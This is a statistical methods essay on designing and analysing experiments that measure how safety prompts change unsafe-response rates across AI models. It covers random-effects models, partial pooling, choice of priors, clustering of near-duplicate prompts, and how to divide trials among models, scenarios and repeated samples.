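The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in its advice on AI evaluation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test.

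Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but very different errors. Suppose a model always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no error, because repeating the test would give the same score. Its generalized accuracy is 50% with a standard error of 5 points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*, gives 5 points in both cases, which is correct for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

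Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three question sets. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also compares two tasks, reading small tables and judging logical arguments, on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. The models were fairly consistent on each table question but varied more from question to question. They were less consistent when repeating the same logic question. Repeated samples would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score, which would benefit more from new questions.

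These definitions concern questions, but they also apply to models. The average over a panel of models corresponds to benchmark accuracy, and the average over a population of models corresponds to generalized accuracy. An estimand in a safety-prompt experiment has to specify both the scenarios and the models it covers, since a team might generalise its results to new scenarios but not to new models, or the reverse.

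### Published intervals for new cases

Few experiments on AI report all three intervals. A clear example is *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026). It compared two ways of recognising emotions in text: Jev, a commercial system that chooses from a list of answers without training on the task, and a small language model trained separately on each dataset. The ten datasets, in five languages, play the same role here as the models on a panel.

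*When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second case from robotics. The researchers trained simulated robot arms on images that showed the target object 10 cm out of place in one of the two camera views, and measured how much this reduced the robots' success on seven tasks.

The table also includes the map-reduce scaffold that Gringras tested for sycophancy. Its intervals are calculated from the five models' published effects, using a standard error of 3 points for each effect.

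| Source | Cases | Average over tested cases | Population average | New case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccolo and colleagues (95%) | 10 datasets | −4.5 to +1.0 | −7.4 to +5.2 | −22 to +20 |
| Jiang and colleagues (90%) | 7 tasks | +2.3 to +9.0 | −2.9 to +17.8 | −17.9 to +41.1 |
| Gringras (95%, calculated) | 5 models | −2 to +3 | −16 to +16 | −38 to +39 |

All figures are in points, though Piccolo and colleagues use points of F1, an accuracy measure. In the robotics row, a positive number means a drop in success. In the emotion experiment, the average difference was about one point, but Jev was 13 points better on one dataset and 18 points worse on another. The average is therefore very little help in choosing an approach for a new dataset.

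In the robotics experiment, the interval for the tested tasks excludes zero, but the other two include it. The average depends heavily on one task. Without that task, the estimated loss falls from 5.5 points to 1.6, and the interval includes zero. Jiang and colleagues warn that their tasks are not a representative sample, because they chose tasks on which an untreated robot succeeded 40% to 90% of the time in a first trial.

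Small panels of models produce wide prediction intervals even when the effect has the same direction in every model. Wang and colleagues' role prompt made all five of their models safer, but the same method gives a prediction interval of about −18 to +56 points for the gain in a sixth model. The interval includes some harm on the log-odds scale too.

Piccolo and colleagues use two labels for their findings. A result holds "on our datasets" if the average over the tested datasets is significant, and is "generalisable to new datasets" if the population average is significant too. The second label is slightly too strong, because a significant population average shows that the effect is positive on average across new datasets, not that it is positive in each one. For example, Jev received this label for outperforming a model trained on a different dataset by 15.5 points on average, yet the prediction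 interval for a new dataset runs from −1 to +32.

### Should models count as a random sample?

Researchers disagree about whether to treat models as random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random but models as fixed. Messing's reason is that researchers usually choose models "with intent" and do not want to generalise to a population of them. His published interval still includes a term for the differences between models, which he acknowledges makes it too wide when the target is a fixed panel. In his simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

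There are good reasons to follow him in some experiments. A company that offers five models to its customers only needs to know the effect on those five. Choosing models deliberately can also be better than choosing them at random. The behavioural science blog Data Colada criticises earlier advice on sampling stimuli for implicitly assuming that any set of stimuli is random or representative. It recommends choosing stimuli that help show whether an effect occurs for the hypothesised reason. In a safety-prompt experiment, that could mean comparing pairs of models that differ only in whether they reason before they answer. Such a panel is a good test of an explanation but provides little information about the average model.

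A team that chose its models deliberately can still make claims about other models. Developers replace models every few months, so most people who read about a safety prompt will use it with a model that was not tested. If a paper tests eight deliberately chosen models and concludes that a prompt works "in large language models", the margin of error from a fixed-effect analysis applies only to those eight. The team can either limit its conclusion to the eight models or accept the wider interval from a random-effects analysis.

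Treating models as random assumes that they were randomly sampled from the population. If the team instead chose the eight models because they were popular, easy to access, or had failed earlier safety tests, the population interval can be centred in the wrong place, and no formula corrects that. The interval is still useful as a minimum test, because if a prompt's interval includes zero even under this generous assumption, the data do not support a general claim.

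### What is the population?

Sometimes a population of models is a real list. Suppose a cloud platform offers 16 models and the team draws the eight in the example at random. It has then already tested half the population, which removes half of the uncertainty due to the choice of models. The variance becomes

(138.6/8) × (1 − 8/16) + 16/8 = 10.7

and the interval for the average over all 16 is −16.7 to −1.3, which excludes zero. If the team tests all 16, the population average and the panel average are the same thing. This approach is underused, given that many developers choose from a short list.

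No list exists of the models that companies have not yet released, so statisticians imagine a process that generates models and call its possible results a superpopulation. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* to predict the test scores of models that nobody has evaluated. Each model family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2, gets its own random level of ability, and a model's size and training data account for differences within the family. The researchers state that their families are a working grouping, not a probability sample from all possible families. Their intervals are valid if the statistical model also describes new families, which random sampling cannot guarantee.

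The effects of a safety prompt may drift over time, because companies train each generation of models to follow system prompts better and to resist known attacks. A prediction interval calculated from this year's models doesn't allow for this drift. A team can test for drift by leaving out its newest model, calculating an interval from the others and checking whether the newest model's estimate falls inside it. If the newest model in the example were the one with an effect of −30, the interval for its estimate, based on the other seven models, would run from −31.7 to +19.7, and the estimate would fall just inside.

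### Families and shared errors

The formulas also assume that each model is an independent draw. But companies release several models at once, build new ones from old ones, and train on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with four options per question, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

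Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no connection between the two. Grouping models by company therefore captures only some of the dependence between them.

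Models that make the same mistakes on exam questions may still respond differently to safety prompts, and the evidence on whether related models respond alike is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the three Qwen models had the three largest gains. But the sentence added in the *History Anchors* experiment had a far larger effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on Claude Haiku 4.5, although both come from Anthropic.

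If effects within a family have a correlation of ρ and each family contributes *k* models, then *m* models provide about as much information on the population average as

*m* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones, ignoring chance error. With ρ = 0.5, eight models from two families of four are worth 3.2 independent models.

A simple remedy is to average the effects within each family and treat the families as the sample. Suppose the eight models are pairs from four companies, with effects of −30 and −22; −15 and −8; −4 and −1; and +2 and +6. The family averages are −26, −11.5, −2.5 and +4. Their mean is still −9, but their standard deviation is 13.0, which gives a standard error of 13.0/√4 = 6.5. With the multiplier of 3.182 for four families, the population interval becomes −29.7 to +11.7, twice as wide as before. A team that can test eight models and wants to generalise should therefore choose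 them from eight companies where possible, instead of testing every size of one company's model.

### Which models should count most?

The simple mean gives every model the same weight, which suits few real questions. If the three models with the largest improvements came from one company and the other five from five different ones, the simple mean would give the first company three times the weight of each of the others. Weighting the companies equally would change the average from −9 to −4.6 points.

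Weighting by use answers a different question, namely how much the prompt changes the unsafe-response rate over all the requests that people send. Suppose one model handles half of all requests and the other seven share the rest equally. If the dominant model is the one with an effect of +6, the weighted average is

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−78/7) = −2.6

with a 95% interval of −6.8 to +1.6 for these eight models. If it is the one with an effect of −30, the average is −18. Companies rarely publish detailed usage figures, so a team may have to calculate the average under several plausible sets of weights. The weights should also reflect risky requests rather than all requests, because a popular model may receive few of them.

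Piccolo and colleagues show that the choice of weights can change a published conclusion. When they weighted each dataset equally, they found no significant difference between the three best untrained systems and the trained ones. When datasets were weighted by number of texts, which favours the two largest test sets, the trained systems scored 1.3 to 2.2 points higher, with intervals that exclude zero. A team should therefore fix the weights before it sees the effects.

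## How does a hierarchical model estimate effects that differ by model?

A developer who uses one of the eight models in the earlier example could look only at that model's result, or assume that the prompt has the same effect on all eight and use the average of −9 points. A hierarchical model combines these two approaches. It is a regression that jointly estimates the average effect, how much the effect varies between AI models, and the effect in each AI model.

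### Partial pooling

For one AI model, the combined estimate is

estimate = weight × own result + (1 − weight) × average result

weight = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

The weight is close to 1 if the AI models really differ a lot or the team measured each one precisely, and close to 0 if most of the observed differences are due to chance. In the example, τ² is 138.6 and the standard error is 4, so the weight is 138.6/(138.6 + 4²), or 0.90.

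Suppose instead that the team had observed the same eight effects but collected fewer responses, so that the standard error was 10. Chance would then account for 100 of the observed variance of 154.6. That would leave 54.6 for τ², and the weight would fall to 0.35.

| Observed effect | Estimate, standard error 4 | Estimate, standard error 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | −27.8 | −16.4 |
| −22 | −20.7 | −13.6 |
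| −15 | −14.4 | −11.1 |
| −8 | −8.1 | −8.6 |
| −4 | −4.5 | −7.2 |
| −1 | −1.8 | −6.2 |
| +2 | +0.9 | −5.1 |
| +6 | +4.4 | −3.7 |

Statisticians call this partial pooling, and the movement towards the average shrinkage. Shrinkage makes sense because the most extreme results in a noisy experiment are usually partly due to luck, so a second experiment would tend to give results closer to the average.

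With the larger standard error, the apparent harm in the last model disappears, but the prompt could still make that model worse. If τ is exactly right, the chance of that is 29%, and the 95% interval around −3.7 runs from −16.6 to +9.2.

### The logistic model

The formula above starts from finished estimates in percentage points. A full hierarchical model starts from the individual responses, which allows it to work in log-odds and to treat the scenarios as a sample too. The log-odds that model *m* gives an unsafe response to scenario *s* are

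α + *a*ₘ + *b*ₛ + *c*ₘₛ + *x*(β + *u*ₘ + *v*ₛ + *g*ⱼ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | 0 for the control prompt, 1 for the safety prompt |
| α | Log-odds of an unsafe response for an average model on an average scenario under the control prompt |
| β | Average effect of the safety prompt |
| *a*ₘ | Random intercept for the model: how far its starting log-odds are from average |
| *u*ₘ | Random slope for the model: how far the prompt's effect in this model is from β |
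| *b*ₛ | Random intercept for the scenario |
| *v*ₛ | Random slope for the scenario |
| *c*ₘₛ | Model-by-scenario term: this model's particular trouble with this scenario |
| *g*ⱼ | How far the effect of wording *j* is from β |

The terms with subscripts are random effects, and each kind comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that the regression estimates. The standard deviation of *u*ₘ is τ, now in log-odds, and that of *g*ⱼ is ω. A team that tested only one wording has to leave *g*ⱼ out. The effect in model *m*, for an average scenario and wording, is β + *u*ₘ.

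The term *c*ₘₛ stops the regression from treating repeated samples from one model and scenario as unrelated observations. The prompt may also have an unusual effect on a model in one scenario. A team with repeated samples can allow for this by adding a second model-by-scenario term inside the brackets.

In common statistical software, the version with one wording takes a single line:

`unsafe ~ prompt + (1 + prompt | model) + (1 + prompt | scenario) + (1 | model:scenario)`

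Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for a random intercept and `prompt` for a random slope. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) has a smaller regression of this form for the AI model Gemma, in which both the starting rate and the effect of an instruction to lie can differ by question.

### Starting rates and effects

The regression also estimates the covariance between *a*ₘ and *u*ₘ, which equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. A negative covariance means the prompt tends to help more in models that are less safe without it.

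Suppose α is −1, β is −0.8, the standard deviations of the intercepts and slopes are 1 and 0.6, and the correlation between them is −0.5. A model whose intercept is one standard deviation above average has an expected effect of −0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −1.1, which lowers its unsafe rate from 50% to 25%. A model whose intercept is one standard deviation below average has an expected effect of −0.5, which lowers its rate from 11.9% to 7.6%.

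Plotting each model's effect against its control rate exaggerates this pattern, because the same control runs are used to calculate both. If a model's control runs are unusually bad by chance, its starting rate looks too high and its improvement too large. The hierarchical model accounts for the chance error in both.

Researchers rarely report the covariance, but *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people who used language models over several sessions, does. The covariance between participants' starting closeness and their change in closeness per session was −0.14, a correlation of about −0.2, so participants who started higher tended to gain slightly less or lose slightly more.

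### Back to percentage points

A Bayesian analysis produces thousands of plausible sets of values for all the parameters, known as draws from the posterior distribution. A team can turn them into an effect in percentage points for one AI model:

1. Take one draw and calculate the log-odds for every scenario, with *x* = 0 and with *x* = 1.
2. Convert each value to a rate with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−log-odds)).
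3. Average the rates over the scenarios and subtract the control average from the safety-prompt average.
4. Repeat for all the draws. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

The estimated effect depends on whether we average over scenarios before or after converting log-odds to rates. Suppose α is 0, β is −1, and the scenarios' intercepts have a standard deviation of 2. On an average scenario, the unsafe rate falls from 50% to 26.9%, a drop of 23 points. Averaged over all scenarios, it falls from 50% to 35.2%, a drop of 15 points, because many scenarios start near 0% or 100% and can hardly change. The 15-point drop is the appropriate figure to report for a set of scenarios.

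To predict the effect in a new model, the team draws a new intercept and slope from their estimated joint distribution in step 1.

### Random intercepts alone

Many published analyses of prompts include random intercepts for AI models but no random slopes. Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, looked for prompts that improve product and news recommendations whatever the model. Each task was to rank ten items, one of which the user had really chosen. For this part of the work, they compared 20 prompts with a simple baseline on five inexpensive models, using data on 1,600 users. Their regression was

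accuracy = baseline + prompt + user + model + accuracy measure + error

They concluded that three prompts, ReAct, Step-Back and Rephrase, worked significantly better "across all datasets and LLMs". ReAct has the model alternate between observations, thoughts and actions. Step-Back has it consider the principles behind the question, and Rephrase has it restate and expand the question before answering. The table shows the published changes in accuracy relative to the baseline, with intervals calculated from the five changes in each row.

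| Prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 | Nova Lite | Average | 95% interval, population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +5.8% | +12.0% | −13.8% | −0.2% | −5.3% | −0.3% | −13% to +12% |
| Step-Back | +4.4% | +8.9% | +5.6% | +3.6% | −11.1% | +2.3% | −7% to +12% |
| Rephrase | +4.5% | +5.9% | +2.4% | +3.0% | +1.7% | +3.5% | +1.4% to +5.6% |

Only Rephrase helped all five models. The regression couldn't distinguish Rephrase from the other two prompts because it assumed each prompt had the same effect on every model. Its random intercepts allow some models to be better at recommendations under all prompts, but don't allow a prompt to help one model and harm another. As in Gupta and Tanwisuth's analysis, such differences go into the error term, and with thousands of observations the standard error is still small.

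ReAct's positive result is also hard to reconcile with the published scores. If every model ranks items for the same users, this regression's estimate for a prompt is the simple average of its effects in the five models, which for ReAct is about zero. Kusano and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models may have influenced the result more than the others, but all models have equal influence when the data are balanced in this way.

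The researchers had already analyzed each model separately and found that ReAct was the worst prompt for GPT-4o mini. This was partly because of the format of its responses. GPT-4o mini ranked three or fewer of the ten items in 21.5% of its responses with ReAct, compared with 1.7% under the baseline, and the researchers filled in the missing ranks at random.

The variance of a random intercept measures how much the average outcome differs between models. It doesn't measure how much the effect of a prompt differs between them. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) measured how much an argument's believability distorts a model's judgment of its logic. Its regression covered ten models and two prompt styles. The random intercepts had a variance of only 0.001, and the paper infers that the effects were consistent across models. The small variance suggests that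 the average distortion was similar in all ten. But it can't show whether prompt style had a similar effect in each, because the regression had no term that let this effect vary by model.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) also used only random intercepts. Telling a story in Chinese instead of English had almost no average effect on models' moral verdicts because, as the paper acknowledges, some models became more lenient and others harsher. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) also found that the effect of language differed among four models, and reported a separate regression for each.

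### A slope for each model

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) included random slopes. It tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks that together covered 63 languages. One possible cause of poor scores was tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens a model's software splits a word into. Higher fertility had no clear average effect on reasoning scores, but the effect varied between models with a standard deviation of about 6 points. These differences accounted for 12.1% of the variance in the scores.

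The 12.1% is a share of all variation in scores, including differences between benchmarks, so it is a poor guide to the size of the slopes. The 6 points are more informative but also uncertain, since Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that with only seven models, their prior assumptions strongly shrank the individual slopes.

A slope variance can also look small when the effect differs substantially between models. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) estimated how the length of a problem affects the failure rate of five models. The average effect was 0.118 for each unit of log length, and the slopes had a variance of 0.006, which the paper describes as very small. That variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.077, about two thirds of the average effect. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about 6% of models would fail less often on longer problems. The paper sensibly treats its slope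 estimates as descriptive because it has only five models.

Some experiments have too little data to estimate every random term. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) used simulations to show that including all possible random effects in a regression prevents false positives but makes real effects harder to detect. It recommends a simpler regression with only the terms the data support. In a safety-prompt experiment, it is reasonable to drop the correlation between intercepts and slopes or the extra model-by-scenario slope. The random slope for models should stay whenever the conclusion is about models in general, even if τ is not significantly above zero, because a test on a small panel of models can easily fail to detect a large τ.

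### All-or-nothing scenarios

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated HiBayES, their framework for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation data, on three sets of results.

The first was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A simple average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate was about 65%, halfway between the two subjects' scores, because it gives the subjects equal weight.

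The second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The hierarchical model and ordinary *t*-tests gave similar estimates of the differences. Each benchmark had hundreds or thousands of questions, so the estimates were already precise, and partial pooling changes precise estimates very little.

The third example is the most useful for safety experiments. It covered 11,650 attempts by four models at 165 agent tasks, with about ten attempts per task and setting. Models usually succeeded at a task every time or never. A standard binomial model handles this badly if it assumes that similar tasks have similar success rates. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate rate for each task from a beta distribution. If the average rate is *p*, the number of successes in *n* attempts has a variance of

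*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)/(φ + 1)]

where a small φ means that most rates are near 0 or 1. With ten attempts, an average rate of 50% and φ = 1, the variance is 5.5 times what the binomial formula gives. The beta-binomial model fitted the results better than the binomial one, by a measure that estimates accuracy on new data. It also estimated a separate effect of reasoning effort for each model and level of difficulty. More effort helped o3-mini at every level, but o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

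Unsafe behaviour often has the same all-or-nothing pattern, with a model failing a scenario in every run or in none. The term *c*ₘₛ in the logistic model can account for much of this pattern. If it can't, the beta-binomial version is an alternative.

The HiBayES paper treats two AI models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule is unreliable because a model with an unsafe rate of 49% to 51% would count as equivalent to one with a rate of 30% to 70%, even though the team has too little data on the second model to tell. It is better to call two models equivalent when the interval for the difference between them contains only differences too small to matter.

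### Near-duplicate scenarios

The random effects *b*ₛ and *v*ₛ assume that each scenario is an independent draw, but many test sets contain near-copies, such as twenty requests for malware that differ only in the programming language. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) presents a hierarchical model designed to find such groups automatically.

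The method first converts each test prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups prompts with similar embeddings into clusters and assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. Because the number of clusters is unknown, the method averages over many possible numbers, giving more weight to those that explain the results better. The overall success rate is the average over clusters, not over prompts.

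The researchers tested it on four kinds of attack from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses. They sent every prompt 25 times to each of two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Clustering reduced the error in predicting results for held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, 100 prompts give as much information as about 18 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.4 times the reported one.

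The choice of clusters can also change a comparison between models. These are the success rates for one attack, which tries to make a model print control codes that can disrupt other software.

| Method | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 31% | 21% |
| Clusters from embeddings | 26% | 24% |
| Clusters labelled by people | 20% | 23% |

The simple average makes Mamba look much more vulnerable, but it looks slightly safer when people label the clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues also report a narrower interval for Mamba with clustering (24% to 28%) than with the simple average (22% to 40%), even though clustering finds fewer independent prompts. This is because the two intervals have different estimands. The wider one allows for a new sample of prompts, while the narrower one covers only the clusters already in the test set.

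They estimated success rates, not the effect of an added safety prompt. The same idea would work for treatment effects if each cluster had its own random intercept and slope and the model kept the terms for individual scenarios. Keeping those terms would also avoid assuming that all scenarios in a cluster are equally difficult.

### Choosing a prior for τ

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior distribution for each parameter that describes which values are plausible before the experiment. With few models, the prior for τ matters most. A common choice is a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. About 95% of its probability lies below twice its scale.

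The table shows three priors applied to the eight models with a standard error of 4 points. The last column gives the weight calculated from the median of τ.

| Prior for τ | Median of τ afterwards | 95% interval | Estimate for the model with +6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 2 points | 6.2 | 4 to 8 | +1.6 |
| Half-normal, scale 10 points | 11.6 | 7 to 20 | +4.4 |
| Uniform | 13.5 | 8 to 29 | +4.8 |

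The first prior assumes that the models hardly differ, and eight results are too few to outweigh it. The other two priors give similar estimates for the individual model but very different upper limits for τ, and therefore different prediction intervals.

For this reason, a team shouldn't copy the priors in the HiBayES examples without thought. The examples give several standard deviations a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. That did little harm when thousands of questions showed that coding and reasoning scores differ by 1.8. But as a prior for τ, it would imply that a prompt's effects almost never have a standard deviation above 0.2, or about 5 points for a model that starts at 50%. The effects of Wang and colleagues' role prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.9 across five models. A scale of 1 is a more reasonable starting point, and the team can repeat the analysis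 with 0.5 and 2 to see whether the conclusions change.

### Checking the model

Before fitting the regression, researchers can simulate results from the priors alone, which statisticians call a prior predictive check. This check reveals when a prior that seems uninformative makes extreme results likely. For example, a normal prior for α with a standard deviation of 10 implies a 65% chance that the average unsafe rate is below 1% or above 99%. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the chance is 0.2%.

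A posterior predictive check simulates new datasets from the fitted regression's estimated parameters and compares them with the real one. The comparison should focus on features that matter for the conclusion. For a safety prompt, these include the number of scenarios that a model always or never fails, the largest harmful effect in any model, and the number of models that got worse. If the real data contain 40 all-or-nothing scenarios and the simulated datasets contain about 10, the regression is missing something, even if the average rates match.

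Researchers can also compare statistical models by how well they predict data left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used this method to choose between separate and partially pooled effects for five laboratory tasks. The comparison favoured partial pooling with an added term for each participant's skill. Leaving out single responses tests predictions for AI models already on the panel, so a team that wants to generalise to new models should leave out one whole model at a time.

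### Predictors of the effect

A hierarchical model can also include predictors that might explain why effects differ, such as a model's developer, its general capability, or whether it reasons before answering. For a yes-or-no feature *z*ₘ, the average effect β becomes β + γ*z*ₘ, where γ is the difference in effect between models with and without the feature. The share of heterogeneity that the predictor explains is

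1 − τ²(with predictor) / τ²(without)

Uppadhyay and colleagues used the same formula for the differences between languages. On tests of knowledge and understanding, adding features such as script, language family and similarity to English to the model reduced the unexplained standard deviation between languages from 7.8 points to 3.5, so these features explain 79% of the variance (90% interval 57% to 93%).

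Suppose that, of the eight models, only the three with the largest improvements (−30, −22 and −15) reason before answering. The average effect is −22.3 points in these three and −1 in the other five. τ falls from 11.8 across all eight models to 4.7 within the two groups, so reasoning before answering appears to explain 84% of the heterogeneity. Partial pooling now moves the +6 result towards −1 instead of −9.

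Such an explanation is convincing only if the team named the predictor in advance. There are 56 ways to choose three models out of eight, so if three models share an irrelevant feature, there is a 1 in 56 chance that they are also the three that improved most. A team that tries ten such features has about a 16% chance of finding at least one match. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested their predictors on 63 languages, far more than the number of models in most safety experiments.

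Capability is an obvious candidate moderator to name in advance. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) fitted a hierarchical regression with one shared effect for all seven of its AI models, and found that instructions to reason made performance worse on questions with deep uncertainty. But in a preregistered check that fitted each AI model separately, the two weakest did not get worse.

### Objections to hierarchical models

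The most common objection, that a handful of AI models is too few to estimate τ, is correct. If the true τ equals the standard error, the calculation used here for the eight models would estimate τ as zero in about 26% of panels of five AI models, and the analysis would then give every AI model the same effect. Software that reports a single best estimate of τ can fail in a similar way. A Bayesian analysis helps because it averages over all plausible values of τ, although with five AI models much of the answer comes from the prior. Even a poor estimate of τ is better than assuming it is zero, as a regression with only random intercepts does.

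More data from the same models can only partly improve predictions for an untested model. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, simulated predictions for groups, such as hospitals, that had contributed no data. With 200 observations in total, the average squared error was 7.12 when they came from 5 groups and 6.22 when they came from 40. No method could have got below 6, because a new group's intercept and slope are unknown. Random slopes improved these predictions only slightly, reducing the error by 4.0% compared with ordinary regression when slopes varied most, while random intercepts alone reduced it by 1.8%. In a safety-prompt experiment, random slopes are therefore useful mainly because they give realistic intervals and an estimate for each tested model.

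Another objection is that normal distributions hide distinct groups, such as the three models with large improvements and the five with little change. With a standard error of 4, partial pooling barely changes the results, so the gap between the groups remains visible in a plot. With a standard error of 10, the estimates range from −16.4 to −3.7 with no visible gap. A team can refit the data with a heavier-tailed distribution or with two separate groups, but it can rarely tell from eight noisy results which is right.

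Shrinkage can also hide a single dangerous model. It reduces the average error over the whole panel, but gives a model that is an exception a worse estimate than its own data would have given. If the prompt raises one model's unsafe rate, a developer who sees only the shrunken estimate of −3.7 could decide to use the prompt on that model. A report can address this by publishing the raw and partially pooled estimates together, along with the probability of harm in each model, so that developers can decide what risk to accept. In the example, a 29% chance of harm would probably be too high, and the next step would be to test that model more. If further runs reduced its standard error to 4 and the observed effect was still +6, the partially pooled estimate would change from −3.7 to about +2.6.

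### Simpler analyses

A team that only wants the average effect often doesn't need a hierarchical model. The team can calculate one paired difference for each AI model and apply a *t*-test to those differences. For the eight AI models, this gives the earlier interval of −19.4 to +1.4. A hierarchical model gives much the same answer when all the standard errors are equal.

The simple method prevents analysts from mistaking thousands of responses for thousands of independent observations. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) illustrates this danger with test items. Its main test used one difference for each of 20 items and gave a *p*-value of 0.007. A further check on only seven of the items treated 98 sets of responses as independent and gave 0.001. With one difference per item, a rank test on seven items can't produce a two-sided *p*-value below 2/2⁷, about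 0.016. The paper notes that the second test overstates the strength of the evidence.

*Lumen-bench* (2026), a large safety test for models that use tools, bases its main claims about language on one paired difference per model. It compares prompts using a logistic regression with standard errors that allow for similarity among responses from the same model. The odds of a violation were 11.5 times as high under a neutral prompt as under one that stressed ethics (95% interval 6.5 to 20.1). The regression covered 27 models and left out three that never caused harm, because their log-odds are minus infinity, so the result applies only to models that failed at least once. A hierarchical model could have kept all 30, since partial pooling gives a finite estimate even for a model with no failures.

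Another simple method is the cluster bootstrap. It draws eight models at random from the panel, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the data from each model together, calculates the average effect, and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of these averages. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but its intervals are too narrow for small panels. For the eight models, the interval is about −17 to −1, which excludes zero, while the *t*-test's interval includes it.

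A bootstrap interval reflects variation only in the units that are resampled, so if a team resamples only the cases, the interval applies to new cases but not to new models. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), an experiment with a safety prompt for medical questions, calculated its intervals from 10,000 paired resamples. It also tested directly whether the prompt's effect differed between models and reported the loss of diagnostic accuracy for each model.

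A sign-flip test checks whether the average effect could be due to chance. If the prompt has no effect, each model's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs. In 24 of them, the average is at least 9 points from zero, so the *p*-value is 24/256, or 0.094. When used to test the population average, the method assumes that the true effects are spread symmetrically around that average. It also needs at least six models to reach the usual 5% threshold. With five, the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, however much the prompt helps each model.

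## How should trials be divided among models, scenarios, wordings and repeated samples?

A team with a fixed budget can test more models, write more scenarios, try more wordings or repeat each request more often. These options cost roughly the same per response, but some can improve the precision of the estimated average effect much more than others.

### The variance of the average effect

Suppose a team tests one wording of a safety prompt on *M* models and *S* scenarios, with *R* samples under each prompt. The effect it measures for one model and one scenario has five parts:

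measured effect = average effect + model's deviation + scenario's deviation + deviation of this combination + chance error

The three deviations have variances τₘ², τₛ² and τₘₛ². The chance error is the error in the difference between two averages, each taken over *R* responses. If a single response has variance σ², each average has chance variance σ²/*R*, and their difference has variance 2σ²/*R*.

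The team then averages over all *MS* combinations. A model's deviation is the same in every scenario, so only other models can average it out, which leaves τₘ²/*M*. In the same way, the scenarios' deviations leave τₛ²/*S*. The last two parts are different in every combination, so the team divides their variances by *MS*. The total is

variance of the average effect = τₘ²/*M* + τₛ²/*S* + τₘₛ²/(*MS*) + 2σ²/(*MSR*)

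This is for conclusions about models in general. For a fixed panel, the first term drops out.

### Six ways to divide the trials

Suppose the four variances are 144, 64, 100 and 1,600 squared percentage points. The 144 means that the prompt's effect has a standard deviation of 12 points between models, close to the estimates for Wang and colleagues' role prompt and for the map-reduce scaffold. The 1,600 corresponds to an unsafe rate of 20%, since 0.2 × 0.8 × 100² = 1,600.

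With 8 models, 20 scenarios and 10 samples, the variance is

144/8 + 64/20 + 100/160 + 3,200/1,600 = 18 + 3.2 + 0.6 + 2 = 23.8

and the standard error is √23.8, or 4.9 points.

| Models | Scenarios | Samples per prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 10 | 3,200 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 20 | 100 | 32,000 | 4.7 |
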